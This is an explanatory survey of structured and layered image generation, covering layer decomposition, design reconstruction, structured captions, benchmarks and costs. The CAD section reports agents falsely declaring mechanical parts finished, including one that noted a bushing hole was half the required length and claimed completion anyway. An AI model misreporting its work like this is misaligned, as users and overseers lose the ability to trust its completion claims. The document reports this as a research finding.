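For the market poster, the stall would be a generated image, and the headline and date would be text. A user could drag the date under the headline without running any model. Changing the oranges to plums would mean generating the stall again, but that couldn't change the text. Each generated layer is still opaque, so the user could move the whole stall but not an individual orange.

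Ye and colleagues report cases instead of scores because they think aesthetic quality and editability are hard to measure. A dense field guide had 120 editable layers in 13 groups, and the review found and repaired layout faults. A travel poster had only 6 layers and passed its review unchanged. The number of layers is weak evidence of how much a user can alter, since a poster with 6 layers may have most of its detail in a single picture whose parts can't be edited separately.

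They also gave the same brief to three systems. GPT Image 2 alone returned a flat image with garbled Chinese characters, and Codex alone left large blank areas and a chaotic layout. The combined system avoided both problems. The system's developers chose this single comparison, and all the cases are single pages. Ye and colleagues expect longer documents to be harder, because type sizes and colours must stay consistent across pages. Li also predicts that the most useful workflows will combine image models with code.

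### Code that runs but builds the wrong part

Mechanical parts allow a stricter test than posters because a program can measure them. In *Done Is Not Correct*, Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G (2026) gave four language models 13 tasks, such as writing Python code for a flange with a ring of bolt holes. A geometry kernel, the part of CAD software that computes solid shapes, measured each result. A grader then checked dimensions, hole positions and volume, with 122 checks in total across the tasks. Each model attempted every task three times under each of three conditions, for 156 attempts per condition.

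In the first condition, the model wrote the code once and received no feedback. In the second, it could revise the code, but had to see the kernel's measurements of the final version before declaring the part finished. The feedback never included the target values or the grader's verdict. In the third, the same model worked in separate roles as planner, coder and checker.

Rodrigues and colleagues counted a result as a silent failure when the code produced a valid solid and the model declared it finished, but the part failed at least one check. Such a part could reach a factory because a silent failure is harder to notice than a crash.

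| Condition | Correct parts | Silent failures | Completion claims that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no feedback | 64.1% | 14.1% | 64.1% |
| Measurement required before claiming | 77.6% | 3.2% | 96.0% |
| Planner, coder and checker | 61.5% | 2.6% | 95.5% |

Across the three conditions, 151 attempts failed. In 95 of them the code never produced a valid solid, and in the other 56 the solid was valid but wrong. Halving or doubling the permitted tolerances changed almost none of the verdicts, so the wrong parts weren't near misses. One model was asked for a plate with four holes and made holes 5 mm deep in a plate 8 mm thick, so they didn't go through, though a picture from above would show four holes in the right places.

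When Rodrigues and colleagues supplied the same measurements but let the models declare success on code they hadn't yet measured, 64.1% of the parts were correct, the same as with no feedback. There were 14 silent failures instead of 5, although the statistical significance of that difference is borderline, and two of the models ran this version three months later than the original. Even under the stricter rule, one agent noted that the hole through its bushing was only half the required length but declared the part finished anyway.

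The benchmark is small, and 13 of the 31 silent failures come from one ambiguous task description, which allows two readings of an L-shaped bracket's depth. Without the bracket, the rate of silent failures falls from 11.1% with no feedback to 1.4% with required measurement. The models tested are no longer the strongest available, and one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6, built all 39 parts correctly when it had to measure first.

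Newer models still differ widely on harder tasks. In *CAD-from-Code*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 85 tasks and used fixed programs to score them from 0 to 1. GPT-6.1 Sol had the best overall score, 0.727, and the weakest model scored 0.293. Gemini 4 Argon scored highest at rebuilding single parts from drawings, with 0.891, but only 0.295 on assemblies, which average 262 components. Some models wrote their own checks, and Li and colleagues observed that these can reinforce a mistaken assumption about the part. In *RealCADBench* (2026), code from GPT-5.4 ran successfully on all 25 assembly tasks, but the surfaces it built scored only 0.10 for overlap with the reference, where 1 is a perfect match.

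Agents that can see their own renders have similar trouble. *BlenderWorld* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 223 Blender tasks, giving them tools to render and inspect the scene. AI judges scored the results against 2,651 yes-or-no criteria and rated their visual quality. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 79.9 out of 100 overall but met every criterion on only 42.2% of the tasks. Fang and colleagues found that models struggled to use what they saw in a render to correct the 3D structure properly, and often built geometry that looked right only from a particular viewpoint.

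## Can an editable structure be recovered from a finished image?

A system can also generate a flat image first and look for the structure afterwards. Canva's Magic Layers and several recent models do this by splitting the picture into layers. A layer is an image with transparent areas, and a design program stacks layers to make the final picture. *Qwen-Image-Layered* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) compared generating layers directly from a prompt with generating a flat image and then splitting it. It judged the flat-first pictures more attractive, though it shows examples rather than scores. *OmniPSD* (2025) argues that pipelines of this kind often accumulate errors. *UniWorld-Design* (2026) also favours generating layers from the start, arguing that people create and edit designs in layers.

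### One picture, many possible stacks

Where a layer F lies over a background B, the colour C of a pixel is

C = a · F + (1 − a) · B

The number a, called alpha, is the layer's opacity at that pixel, from 0 (invisible) to 1 (solid). Combining layers is simple arithmetic, but separating them has no unique answer because, as *Cycle-Consistent Tuning for Layered Image Decomposition* (2026) points out, there are more unknowns than inputs. A colour pixel supplies three numbers, but the formula has seven unknowns: three for F, three for B and one for a.

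A grey pixel with C = 0.5, where 0 is black and 1 is white, could be solid grey, since 1 · 0.5 + 0 · B = 0.5, or white at half opacity over black, since 0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · 0 = 0.5. The two look identical until someone edits them. If the user changes the background to white, the solid grey stays at 0.5, but the half-transparent white becomes 0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · 1 = 1 and disappears into the background. In the solid case, B is also multiplied by 0, so the picture contains no direct evidence of what lies behind the layer, and a decomposer has to invent it.

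The number of layers is ambiguous too. The market poster's awning could be one layer or one per stripe. In *LayerD*, Suzuki, Liu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a logo made of an illustration and text, where the right split depends on context. They note that even people are inconsistent about how finely to divide a design.

LayerD works from front to back. A model trained on human-made designs estimates alpha for everything that nothing else covers, and a second model fills in the background behind it. The layer's colour then follows from the same formula:

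F = (C − (1 − a) · B) / a

For the grey pixel, a = 0.5 and B = 0 give F = 1, which is white. If the model wrongly estimates a = 0.8, the result is F = 0.625, a light grey, and the stack still reproduces the original pixel exactly. A perfect match with the picture therefore doesn't show that the layers are right. LayerD repeats these steps on the filled-in background until it finds nothing more to extract. Suzuki and colleagues didn't use generative models to fill in the background because they often inserted new objects.

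### Models that produce the whole stack

Alibaba's Qwen-Image-Layered is a diffusion model that generates all the layers together, guided by the latent of the flat image. Zhang and colleagues trained it on layers from Photoshop files, with at most 20 per image. They merged layers that didn't overlap to keep the number down, so even the training examples don't always preserve the designer's own structure. In the market poster, for example, the headline and the date could end up in one layer. According to The Decoder's *Alibaba's Qwen releases AI model that splits images into editable layers*, the released model splits an image into 3 or 8 layers and can split any of those again.

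Zhang and colleagues compared Qwen-Image-Layered with LayerD on Crello, a dataset of design templates. They measured how well the recovered transparency overlapped with the original, where 1 is perfect. Qwen-Image-Layered scored 0.871 and LayerD 0.752. When the scoring allowed up to five merges of neighbouring layers, the scores rose to 0.916 and 0.865. More than half of the original gap therefore came from differences in how the two divided the designs into layers, which may not matter to a user.

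Ant Group, another Chinese company, released a competing model through its inclusionAI team. TechNode's *Ant Group opens weights for Ming image model targeting design work* (2026) describes a family with one model for generating designs and another for splitting them. The documentation for inclusionAI's *Ming-Image-0.2-Design-Layer* lists two additions since the previous version. The model can divide a drawn character into body parts and clothes, ordered by which covers which, so that an animator can move them. It can also extract whatever lies inside boxes supplied by the user, who can therefore decide what counts as an element.

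Layers are harder to recover from photographs than from posters. The model in *PixelART* (2026) was trained only on design templates and needs bounding boxes from a user or a detector. On photographs, it more often merged several things into one layer, split one object across layers, or left parts of an object in the background.

### A design file rebuilt branch by branch

A transparent layer containing the headline is still a picture of words. To change the wording, a user needs the text, the font and its size. Yun, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ReDesign*, recover these as well, and their system writes a JSON hierarchy that resembles a layout. A vision-language model, the controller, treats the whole image as the root of a tree and keeps splitting it into smaller parts. For the market poster, it might work like this:

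1. Text-recognition software reads HARBOUR MARKET and 12 June. Other tools cut out the letters and fill the gaps they leave.
2. Qwen-Image-Layered, which ReDesign uses as one of its tools, separates the stall from the background.
3. A simple algorithm splits any layer whose contents don't touch, such as two crates standing apart. Where objects overlap, the controller identifies the one in front and other models cut it out.
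4. Plain shapes become vector paths, photographic parts stay as images, and a font-recognition service identifies the lettering.

After every split, a verifier compares the new parts with the piece they came from, checking for added or duplicated objects and missing content. It can accept the split, remove the faulty parts, or have the split redone with a different tool or setting. An error therefore affects only one branch, and the system can work on other branches at the same time. In one test, ReDesign averaged about 29 tool calls and three US cents in model fees per design.

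### Replaying a designer's edits

Yun and colleagues built the Figma Edit Replay Benchmark from 909 original files made in the design program Figma. Because each file contains the designer's own elements, the benchmark can check whether an edit has the same effect on the original and on the reconstruction. It contains 14,796 edits, each of which runs as follows:

1. The system receives a flat image of the design and reconstructs an editable version.
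2. The benchmark picks an element in the original file and finds the recovered element, or group of elements, that matches it best. If nothing matches well enough, it skips the edit.
3. It makes the same change to both versions. The change may delete, move, rotate or recolour the element, alter its opacity or stacking order, or replace its text.
4. It renders both versions and compares them using SSIM, a measure of similarity on which identical images score 1. For text edits, it also checks how much of the new wording is readable.

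The benchmark has no pass mark, so success is a matter of degree. Yun and colleagues plot the replay scores instead of tabulating them, and ReDesign ranks first for every type of edit. Qwen-Image-Layered and LayerD remained competitive at deleting and rotating elements, but did worse on edits that required identifying exactly which pixels belonged to each element. For instance, when an element was recoloured, the new colour often spread into the background.

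Separate tests on the same files measured how closely each reconstruction matched the original before any edit. PSNR measures how close the pixels are to the original's, and F1 combines the share of original elements found with the share of recovered elements that were correct. Higher scores are better on both.

| System | Picture (PSNR) | Elements (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| VTracer, which traces shapes | 20.5 | 0.309 |
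| LayerD | 16.1 | 0.350 |
| Qwen-Image-Layered | 26.2 | 0.429 |
| Agent with the same tools, one check at the end | 13.9 | 0.527 |
| ReDesign | 26.3 | 0.535 |

ReDesign's advantage is that it both reproduces the picture and finds its elements well. Qwen-Image-Layered reproduced the picture almost as closely, and the simpler agent found the elements almost as reliably but damaged the picture. An F1 of 0.535 is still far from a full match. Some of the mismatch is harmless, because a reconstruction can look right even if it divides the design differently from how its designer did, and users can ask ReDesign for a finer or coarser split.

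More structure can also make the picture worse. When Yun and colleagues limited the tree to two levels on a subset of the files, the result looked more like the original (PSNR rose from 25.6 to 28.4) but gave users less to edit (F1 fell from 0.519 to 0.381).

### Reconstruction through code

A system could place the entire flat image in an SVG file as a single picture. The file would look perfect, but the user couldn't edit anything in it. *DrawAI* (Cao, Kong and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark designed to catch this shortcut. It scores fidelity and editability separately, then averages the two scores. The benchmark has 80 images, 20 each of scientific figures, slides, posters and diagrams, and half of the images are AI-generated. Fixed programs score 9 of the 39 criteria, and a vision-language model judges the other 30. The model agreed with the consensus of five experts on 80% to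 93% of the items, depending on the category.

Their own system uses two agents. The first examines the image with tools that find regions and read text, then writes a plan listing every element and how to rebuild it. For the market poster, the plan might list the headline as editable text, the awning as vector shapes and the oranges as a cropped picture. The second agent writes a program that produces an SVG file. The agent then renders the file, compares it with the original and corrects the code, for up to five rounds.

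With GPT-5.5 as the underlying model, DrawAI scored 91.0 out of 100 overall, while three specialised systems using the same model scored 73.7, 73.4 and 41.0. GPT-5.5 also beat all three specialised systems without DrawAI's workflow, scoring 82.9 with only the image, a basic instruction and OpenAI's coding environment, Codex. Across all the models and coding environments that Cao and colleagues compared, the workflow raised average editability from 56.4 to 74.0 but fidelity only from 75.7 to 78.7.

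How a reconstruction looks can be a poor guide to how editable it is, and text shows this most clearly. With the workflow, the 13 models averaged 86.7 for reproducing text but only 61.2 for making it editable. When Cao and colleagues removed the text-recognition tool from the GPT-5.5 version, the text's editability fell by 22 points but its fidelity fell by only 3, so a user comparing screenshots would have noticed little difference.

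The experts also opened 200 reconstructions as PowerPoint files and rated them from 1 to 5. About 80% of the ratings were 3 or higher, but a 3 means a usable starting point that still needs substantial work. Posters did worst, with 70% of ratings at 3 or higher. The best-scoring configuration cost about $410 for all 80 images, or roughly $5 each.

### A later reading of the picture

Recovered layers can make an image editable without showing how a system made it. The decomposer receives only the pixels. Suppose two systems produce the same market poster, one from a layout that specifies oranges and the other from a prompt that doesn't mention fruit. The decomposer can't distinguish the two cases, so its layers can't be a record of either process.

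Recovered files can also hide errors. If the original layout specifies plums and the renderer draws oranges, anyone who compares the layout with the picture can see the rendering error. A file recovered from the picture would contain oranges, so it would match the picture and the error would not show. Yun and colleagues recommend telling users that a recovered file is only an approximate reconstruction.

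DrawAI's plan and the history that ReDesign stores for each branch are both readable, but they describe the reconstruction rather than the original generation. The combined system from Ye and colleagues builds a page in code from the start and saves an "Agent Design Replay". This replay records the design process, including how the agent broke down the brief, the prompts for each picture, the changes to the code and the final repairs. However, the agent's stated reasons may not match the computation behind its choices.

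Researchers can at least test whether a layout affects an image by changing the layout. Changing a layer recovered from a finished image affects only the new version, so it can't show what determined the original.

### What recovery leaves for a readable stage to do

For a user who only wants to alter a finished picture, good recovery removes much of the reason to build the generator around a layout. It works on images from any source, including old posters whose design files are lost. Once the date is a separate layer, moving it also leaves the pixels of every other layer unchanged. FIBO can't guarantee this because it renders the whole poster again. Image-editing models have the same weakness. In examples from Yun and colleagues, Google's Nano Banana 2 often altered other regions when asked to move or rotate one element.

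Moving a layer may still expose an area that the decomposer had to fill in, and an object's shadow won't move with it if the shadow is in another layer. Replacing oranges with plums requires new pixels, so layers alone aren't enough. *Editing Images into Reusable Layers via Compositional Edit-Prior Distillation* (2026) presents a model that edits a flat image and produces the layers of the edited version together.

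A system that already has a layout could pass its boxes to the decomposer, but the benefit may be small. *Detect Anything in Graphic Design* (2026) tested a layer model with boxes from a trained detector and with the true boxes from the design files. The layers recombined into an equally accurate picture in both cases, so the detector's boxes were nearly as good as the true ones for the visible parts of a design.

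The readable stage has a clearer advantage before the image is rendered, because a user can move the date in the market poster's layout directly. With recovery, the system must first render the poster and then separate it into editable parts.

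## Does writing out the structure improve the result, and what does it cost?

A readable layout lets a user correct a picture before the system draws it. Controlled experiments suggest that training models on detailed structured descriptions also improves their images, mainly because these descriptions contain more information than ordinary captions. Brackets and field names seem to contribute little by themselves. The benefit depends on a capable prompter, which adds time to each picture and can introduce mistakes.

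### Long structured captions against short ones

In the simplest comparison, Gutflaish and colleagues trained two 1-billion-parameter image models on the same licensed images for 100,000 steps, one with long captions in FIBO's format and the other with short captions. They then used FID to compare each model's output with 30,000 photographs from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes.

To compute FID, a recognition network turns each image into a list of numbers that describe its content. For the real images, these lists have a mean m₁ and a covariance matrix S₁, which records how the numbers vary together. The generated images have m₂ and S₂. The score is

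FID = |m₁ − m₂|² + trace(S₁ + S₂ − 2 · (S₁S₂)^½)

FID is 0 when the generated and real images have identical statistics. It rises if the generated images have the wrong content on average or vary less than the real ones. FID doesn't measure whether an image matches its prompt.

The model trained on long structured captions had an FID of 19.01, and the other had 34.04. The gap is large, but length and structure changed together, so we can't tell which of them helped. If each model generated its test images from captions in its own style, the long captions also gave one model far more information about the photographs. FID can also change a lot for other reasons in models this small. Replacing the T5-XXL text encoder, as described earlier, improved it by 21 points.

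Merchant, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)*, kept the information in the captions constant and changed only its order. They captioned 19 million images with four short statements each, covering the subject, the setting, the aesthetics and the camera. They fine-tuned each of two existing image models twice, once with the statements in that order and once with them shuffled differently for every image. Two other models estimated the probability that each generated picture matched its caption.

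The fixed order raised these probabilities by 0.002 to 0.016, for example from 0.812 to 0.828 for Stable Diffusion 2. The gain was at most 0.003 in shorter training runs. Merchant and colleagues call the improvements significant, but they report one run per version and no margins of error, so chance could explain much of the difference. A consistent order therefore can't account for a gap as large as FIBO's.

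### Measuring how much a caption reveals

Chen and colleagues at ByteDance adapted two earlier metrics to measure the information in a caption separately from its length.

Grounded Perplexity Gain (GPG) is based on how much easier a caption becomes to predict when a vision-language model can see the picture:

GPG = Σ m(t) · [ log p(y(t) | image, earlier tokens) − log p(y(t) | earlier tokens) ]

Here y(t) is the caption's token at position t, and p is the probability that the model, called the judge, assigns to that token. The factor m(t) is 1 for content tokens and 0 for JSON punctuation and boilerplate.

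Suppose a caption for the market poster describes the date as red. The judge might give "red" a probability of 0.1 from the preceding text alone and 0.9 after seeing the poster. The word then adds log(0.9 / 0.1) ≈ 2.2 to the total. A word that is easy to guess from the preceding text adds almost nothing, and a false one lowers the total because the image makes it less likely. Because GPG is a sum, a longer caption can still score somewhat higher.

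Effective Detailness (ED) needs no probabilities. Gemini 3 Pro lists what is visible in the image, and GPT-5.4 separately lists what the caption states and matches the two lists. P is the share of the caption's attributes that the image supports, and R is the share of the image's attributes that the caption mentions. Then

ED = 1.25 · P · R / (0.25 · P + R)

This formula gives accuracy (P) more weight than coverage (R). A caption with P = 0.9 and R = 0.5 scores 0.78, while one with P = 0.5 and R = 0.9 scores 0.55. Chen and colleagues chose this weighting because a false statement teaches the model something untrue, which is worse than leaving a detail out.

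### The same images with fifteen kinds of caption

They then trained BAGEL, an image model with 7 billion parameters, fifteen times. Every run had the same starting point, images and amount of training, and only the captions differed. The training loss in the table is the average squared error in predicting ε − z, the direction from image to noise in the earlier diffusion formula.

| Captions | GPG | ED | Training loss |
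|---|---|---|---|
| Prose, short | 106.3 | 0.759 | 0.44523 |
| Prose, medium | 110.1 | 0.751 | 0.44542 |
| Prose, long | 112.5 | 0.754 | 0.44536 |
| L5, base fields | 111.6 | 0.749 | 0.44664 |
| L6, with bounding boxes | 128.3 | 0.759 | 0.44384 |
| L7, with scene context | 141.5 | 0.772 | 0.44275 |
| L8, with dynamic attributes | 164.8 | 0.793 | 0.44074 |
| L9, with depth and relationships | 191.8 | 0.819 | 0.43843 |
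| L10, with photography of each element | 210.5 | 0.833 | 0.43699 |
| L10, positions on a 3 × 3 grid | 151.0 | 0.778 | 0.44293 |
| L10, positions on a 5 × 5 grid | 152.2 | 0.785 | 0.44205 |
| L10, positions on a 9 × 9 grid | 154.4 | 0.787 | 0.44093 |
| L10 without scene context | 168.5 | 0.799 | 0.44052 |
| L10 without bounding boxes | 204.7 | 0.807 | 0.43843 |
| L10 without relationships | 207.2 | 0.808 | 0.43706 |

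Longer prose made almost no difference to the loss, while each group of fields from L6 to L10 lowered it. L5 may be the most informative row, because its captions are in JSON but have about the same GPG as the prose, and their loss is slightly higher. Putting a description into fields did not help the model until the fields contained more about the image.

Two formulas summarise the sweep:

loss = 0.4549 − 0.0000845 · GPG

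loss = 0.4200 · ED^(−0.2073)

The correlations are −0.984 for the first formula and −0.971 for the second (with ED and the loss on logarithmic scales), where −1 is a perfect fit. Chen and colleagues also fitted the formulas to only the prose captions and the six levels, then used them to predict the loss of the other six conditions. The average errors were 0.0005 and 0.0008, which are small compared with the full range of losses, about 0.0097, so a developer could use GPG to screen caption formats before paying for another training run.

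The relation is calibrated for only one model and one recipe. The team trained each condition only once and settled the scoring rules for both measures while working on this sweep. If ED weighted accuracy and coverage equally, the share of the variation in loss that it explains would fall from 94% to 54%.

The sweep also doesn't show whether prose that stated every position, distance and camera setting would work as well as the fields. The longer prose captions elaborate on the same facts in more words, and even the longest has only about half the GPG of L10. The flat result is good evidence that padding doesn't help.

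### Which fields matter

Removing one group of fields from L10 at a time gives a rough measure of its value.

| Fields removed from L10 | Increase in training loss |
|---|---|
| Scene context | 0.00353 |
| Bounding boxes | 0.00144 |
| Depth | 0.00015 |
| Relationships | 0.00007 |
| Atmosphere and lighting | 0.00004 |

For the market poster, scene context would include the setting and whatever is behind the stall. The last three increases are too small to distinguish from zero, because the loss typically fluctuated by about 0.00035 near the end of a single run.

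Depth and relationships looked more useful when the researchers built the record up level by level, since adding them to L8 lowered the loss by 0.0023. One explanation is that the fields overlap. If the relationship field records that the oranges rest on the stall, the boxes and depth values already imply part of that. Designers could perhaps drop some fields from a schema without making the image much worse, although a user might still want them for editing.

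Puzzlingly, all three grids produced a higher loss and much lower GPG than removing the boxes. This suggests that the grid captions lost more than exact positions, so they are a poor test of whether coordinates work better than phrases such as "top left".

### From training loss to finished images

Lower training loss did lead to better pictures. For each test prompt, Gemini 3 Pro wrote one L10 description, and a program deleted fields from it to make the shorter levels. The BAGEL model trained on each level then generated an image from that level's description. On GenEval2, a benchmark of compositional prompts, the score rose from 46.8 at L5 to 57.7 at L10.

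An AI judge also compared images from L8 and L10 with those from L5 on 150 prompts. Its net preference over L5, the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses, was 22.7 for L8 and 26.0 for L10. The last 571 tokens improved the GenEval2 score by almost 5 points but made little difference to the judge's overall preference.

For their final system, Chen and colleagues trained the larger Qwen-Image on structured prompts. As a control, they retrained the same renderer and prompter on prose prompts, with the same images and budget. In the table, WISE tests world knowledge and CoReBench tests composition and reasoning. The last column gives scores for the part of CoReBench that tests lettering.

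| System based on Qwen-Image | GenEval2 | WISE | CoReBench | Lettering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt only | 33.8 | 0.62 | 58.9 | 85.5 |
| Official prompt enhancer | 52.8 | 0.83 | 74.7 | 65.0 |
| Retrained with prose | 56.2 | 0.84 | 76.1 | 68.0 |
| Retrained with structured prompts | 72.5 | 0.89 | 85.2 | 72.1 |

Much of the improvement comes from expanding the prompt, even without structure. On CoReBench, the official enhancer, which writes prose, added about 16 points, retraining with prose added a further 1.4, and the structured prompts added another 9.1. The structured system also beat the prose control on older benchmarks, but by smaller margins. It scored 0.94 against 0.91 on GenEval and 90.7 against 87.8 on DPG-Bench, which uses long, dense prompts.

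The prose control is a strong test because it rules out extra training as the explanation. But the prose captions may have contained fewer facts, as they did in the sweep, so the control doesn't fully separate the effect of format from the effect of information.

Lettering got worse with every kind of expansion. A fuller description might improve the market stall but make the words HARBOUR MARKET more likely to be misspelled. Expansion may not explain the whole drop, because the score for the original prompt comes from a published leaderboard and an earlier release of Qwen-Image. FIBO is also weaker at text than at most other things. On PRISM-Bench, which uses an AI judge, it scored 87.8 for matching prompts overall but 66.5 in the text category, where the prose-trained Qwen-Image scored 76.1.

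The advantage of structured prompts nearly disappears when the prompter has no special training. Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write both prose and structured prompts for the same renderer. Against a common baseline, the judge's net preference was 36.0 for prose and 37.3 for structured prompts, and the judge rated the images from prose prompts slightly higher for structural coherence. ByteDance's trained prompter scored 42.0.

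### Rebuilding a picture from its description

People struggle to check a picture against a thousand-word caption, but they can compare two pictures easily. Gutflaish and colleagues used this fact in an evaluation called Text-as-a-Bottleneck Reconstruction (TaBR):

1. A captioning model describes a real image.
2. Two image models each generate a picture from the description alone.
3. People choose the picture that looks more like the original.

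In the TaBR test on 60 images, FIBO won 59.2% of its comparisons with Qwen-Image and lost 22.0%, with the rest tied. It won 76.9% against FLUX.1-dev and 90.5% against Stable Diffusion 3.5. In a separate vote on which picture people preferred, FIBO and Qwen-Image were nearly even, at 42.1% and 40.2%. TaBR therefore detects a difference in how much of a detailed description the image keeps, which doesn't show up in ordinary preference votes.

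The test can't identify the cause of a failure. If the rebuilt poster lacks the stripes on the awning, the captioning model may have omitted them or the renderer may have ignored them. The test also starts from a finished image, while a real user starts with a short request and relies on the prompter's guesses. Rival models that receive captions in FIBO's format are at a disadvantage because they weren't trained on that format, and FLUX.1-dev discards everything after 512 tokens.

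The CLIP test from Reve, mentioned earlier, works in a similar way but without human voters.

| Regions in the layout | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | 0.865 | 0.905 | 0.913 | 0.923 | 0.927 | 0.929 |

The first ten regions account for 0.040 of the total gain of 0.064, so a short layout may provide most of the benefit for a simple poster. Because each new region also adds information, these figures fit ByteDance's explanation and are weak evidence about the effect of the layout format itself.

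Reve ran the test on its own model, and its announcement doesn't give the number of test images or explain how the company produced the layouts. The announcement also reports a "large-scale ablation" in which layout models consistently beat prompt-based models of the same size. That would be the most useful comparison, but Reve gives no scores, model sizes or training budgets, and outsiders can't tell whether the prompt-based models had equally informative captions.

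### Time, tokens and annotation

In ByteDance's system, the prompter takes about 6 to 9 seconds and the renderer 5 to 10 seconds for a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel image, so writing the structure first roughly doubles the wait.

The loop of judging and revising described earlier adds to this. Each round includes three separate calls to a Gemini judge and takes 20 to 35 seconds in all. With a limit of eight rounds, the trained prompter used 2.31 on average, or roughly 45 to 80 seconds per image. The net preference rose from 42.0 to 54.7, and a limit of four rounds gave almost the same result, 54.0.

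Training the prompter helped more than repeated attempts. With eight rounds, the untrained prompter reached only 24.0, well below what the trained one achieved in a single attempt. But to teach the prompter to reason, Chen and colleagues had to generate 172,208 worked examples, and the Gemini filter described earlier rejected about two thirds of them.

A structured prompt also increases the renderer's computation. In Qwen-Image, the poster takes up 4,096 image tokens. With a prompt of about 30 tokens, attention compares 4,126 tokens with one another in every block at every step, or 17 million pairs each time. A full structured prompt of 1,374 tokens raises this to about 30 million. Attention is only part of the computation, so the total rises by a smaller proportion.

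Captioning the training images is a large upfront expense. FIBO's 120 million captions average 1,160 tokens, so Gemini 2.5 wrote about 139 billion tokens. ByteDance's annotation pipeline runs several models on each image and makes further passes for each object. The costs of each use are easier to reduce. Using Bria's small, open 4-billion-parameter prompter lowered FIBO's overall prompt-matching score on PRISM-Bench only from 87.8 to 86.4.

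### Mistakes the renderer inherits

The renderer draws what the prompter writes, so a weak prompter can lead to poor images even when the renderer is good. Chen and colleagues kept the renderer fixed and varied the size of an untrained Qwen3.5 prompter. On GenEval++, another test of compositional prompts, the system scored 46.4% with a 0.8-billion-parameter prompter and 86.8% with a 397-billion-parameter one. The smallest model often repeated itself while reasoning and never reached valid JSON.

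Larger prompters make subtler mistakes. They may omit the relation that makes one object rest on another, which can leave the object floating. They may also list more elements than the renderer can draw, such as a separate box for each of sixty oranges on the market stall, when "a pile of oranges" would work better. The repair loop fixes these errors by adding the missing relation or merging the elements.

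A wrong guess can also produce a good picture of the wrong thing. If the prompter places the market indoors, the renderer will draw a hall. ByteDance's judge compares the picture only with the original request, which doesn't specify indoors or outdoors, so it has no basis for marking the picture down. The user has to notice the error in the description or in the finished poster.

### The case for learned representations

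Some researchers would rather let a model learn its own internal representation than have people design the fields of a schema. Rich Sutton argued more generally in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that methods which learn from more data and computation have repeatedly overtaken methods built on human knowledge. Schema designers use human knowledge to decide in advance which distinctions matter, and a larger model might find better ones.

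Texture, mood and light are the strongest examples of what the written structure leaves out. FIBO's schema suggests words such as "rough" for texture and "serene" for mood, and its captioning instructions limit the description of artistic style to three words. These words can't specify the grain of the stall's planks or how sunlight through a striped awning tints the fruit below. The light also crosses every region of the poster, so it doesn't belong in any one box. The poster's latent has 262,144 numbers to record such effects.

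ByteDance's results are compatible with this argument but don't prove it. Removing the atmosphere and lighting fields hardly changed the training loss, perhaps because the words give too little information or because other fields already imply the light. GPG can't settle the question because it excludes the global fields for atmosphere, lighting, style and photography. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that people designed their schema by hand and that finding a better one automatically remains an open problem.

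The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a more direct approach. A vision-language model converts the prompt into vectors that guide the image model. When a user edits a picture, the picture's latent also goes into the model, so the planks can keep their grain even though nobody described it. By contrast, FIBO's inspire mode loses whatever its caption omits.

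Qwen-Image-2.0 still uses written structure. Its 9-billion-parameter prompt enhancer turns short requests into "structured, detail-rich prompts". The Qwen team also uses structured captions for diagrams and flowcharts, because it found that natural language was often insufficient for describing them. The enhancer is trained partly on scores for the finished images, so it can learn what to write while its text remains readable. This is a reasonable compromise because it uses words for composition and vectors for appearance.

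None of these studies tested whether learned representations outperform readable ones as models grow. Larger language models write better structured prompts, so the readable approach also benefits from scale, but ByteDance's fifteen-condition sweep used a renderer of only one size. Testing the question would require training renderers of several sizes with each approach and checking whether the advantage of the fields shrinks as the renderers grow.

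### Structured models on public leaderboards

Public rankings show that a model built around layouts, such as Reve's, can compete with the best. Arena (2026) asks people to choose between two images made from the same prompt by anonymous models. On June 3, 2026, Reve ranked second overall with a rating of 1,280, behind OpenAI at 1,384 and ahead of Google at 1,269. In Arena's newest art ranking, dated November 29, Reve 2.1 was tenth with 1,295, and OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst led with 1,422. The two lists cover different categories, so comparing them doesn't show how far Reve fell.

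Other structured models rank lower. Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard*, in a version that includes models released up to September 2026, also ranked GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst first, with a score of 1195. NVIDIA's Cosmos3, which uses structured JSON captions, scored 986. Bria's highest-placed model scored 880, and FIBO Lite, a smaller version of FIBO, scored 826. On the usual Elo scale, Sunburst would win about 89% of comparisons with FIBO Lite.

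These rankings can't show how much structure helps or hurts, because the models also differ in size, training data, budget and age. For example, FIBO Lite dates from November 2025 and costs $20 per 1,000 images, while Sunburst dates from September 2026 and costs about $211.

The division between structured and direct models is also unclear. Qwen-Image-2.0 rewrites prompts before rendering. According to Duke University's *A New Top Banana* (2026), GPT Image 2 makes a spatial map of the objects and plans the layout before it draws. This account doesn't come from OpenAI, but if it is correct, Reve's closest rivals may use a similar plan without showing it to users.

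Voters also see only the finished images, so a model that puts the date where the user wanted it can lose to one that draws a more attractive fruit stall.

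## Does the readable structure really control the output?

A readable layout makes an image generator more transparent only if the layout determines the picture. Benchmark scores can't show whether it does, because better pictures on average don't prove that any particular field had its intended effect. A more direct test is to change one field and see how the picture changes.

### How to test a field

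Write the output as

x = G(r, s)

Here r is the intermediate representation, s is the random seed and G is the renderer. To test a field, change it, which turns r into r′, and render both versions with the same seed:

x = G(r, s)

x′ = G(r′, s)

The test asks whether the intended attribute took its new value in x′, and how much else changed. Change in parts of the output that an edit was not meant to touch is called spillover. For an edit confined to one region, a simple measure is the average difference between the two pictures over the N pixels outside that region, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1:

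spillover = (1/N) · Σ |x(p) − x′(p)|

The seed has to stay fixed because new noise can change the picture even when the layout stays the same. Repeating the test with several seeds also makes sense, since a single seed may happen to work well.

Suppose someone changes the date on the market poster from red to blue and tests a learned renderer with four seeds. The numbers in this example are invented.

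| Seed | Is the date blue? | Spillover |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0.01 |
| 2 | Yes | 0.02 |
| 3 | No | 0.00 |
| 4 | Yes | 0.13 |

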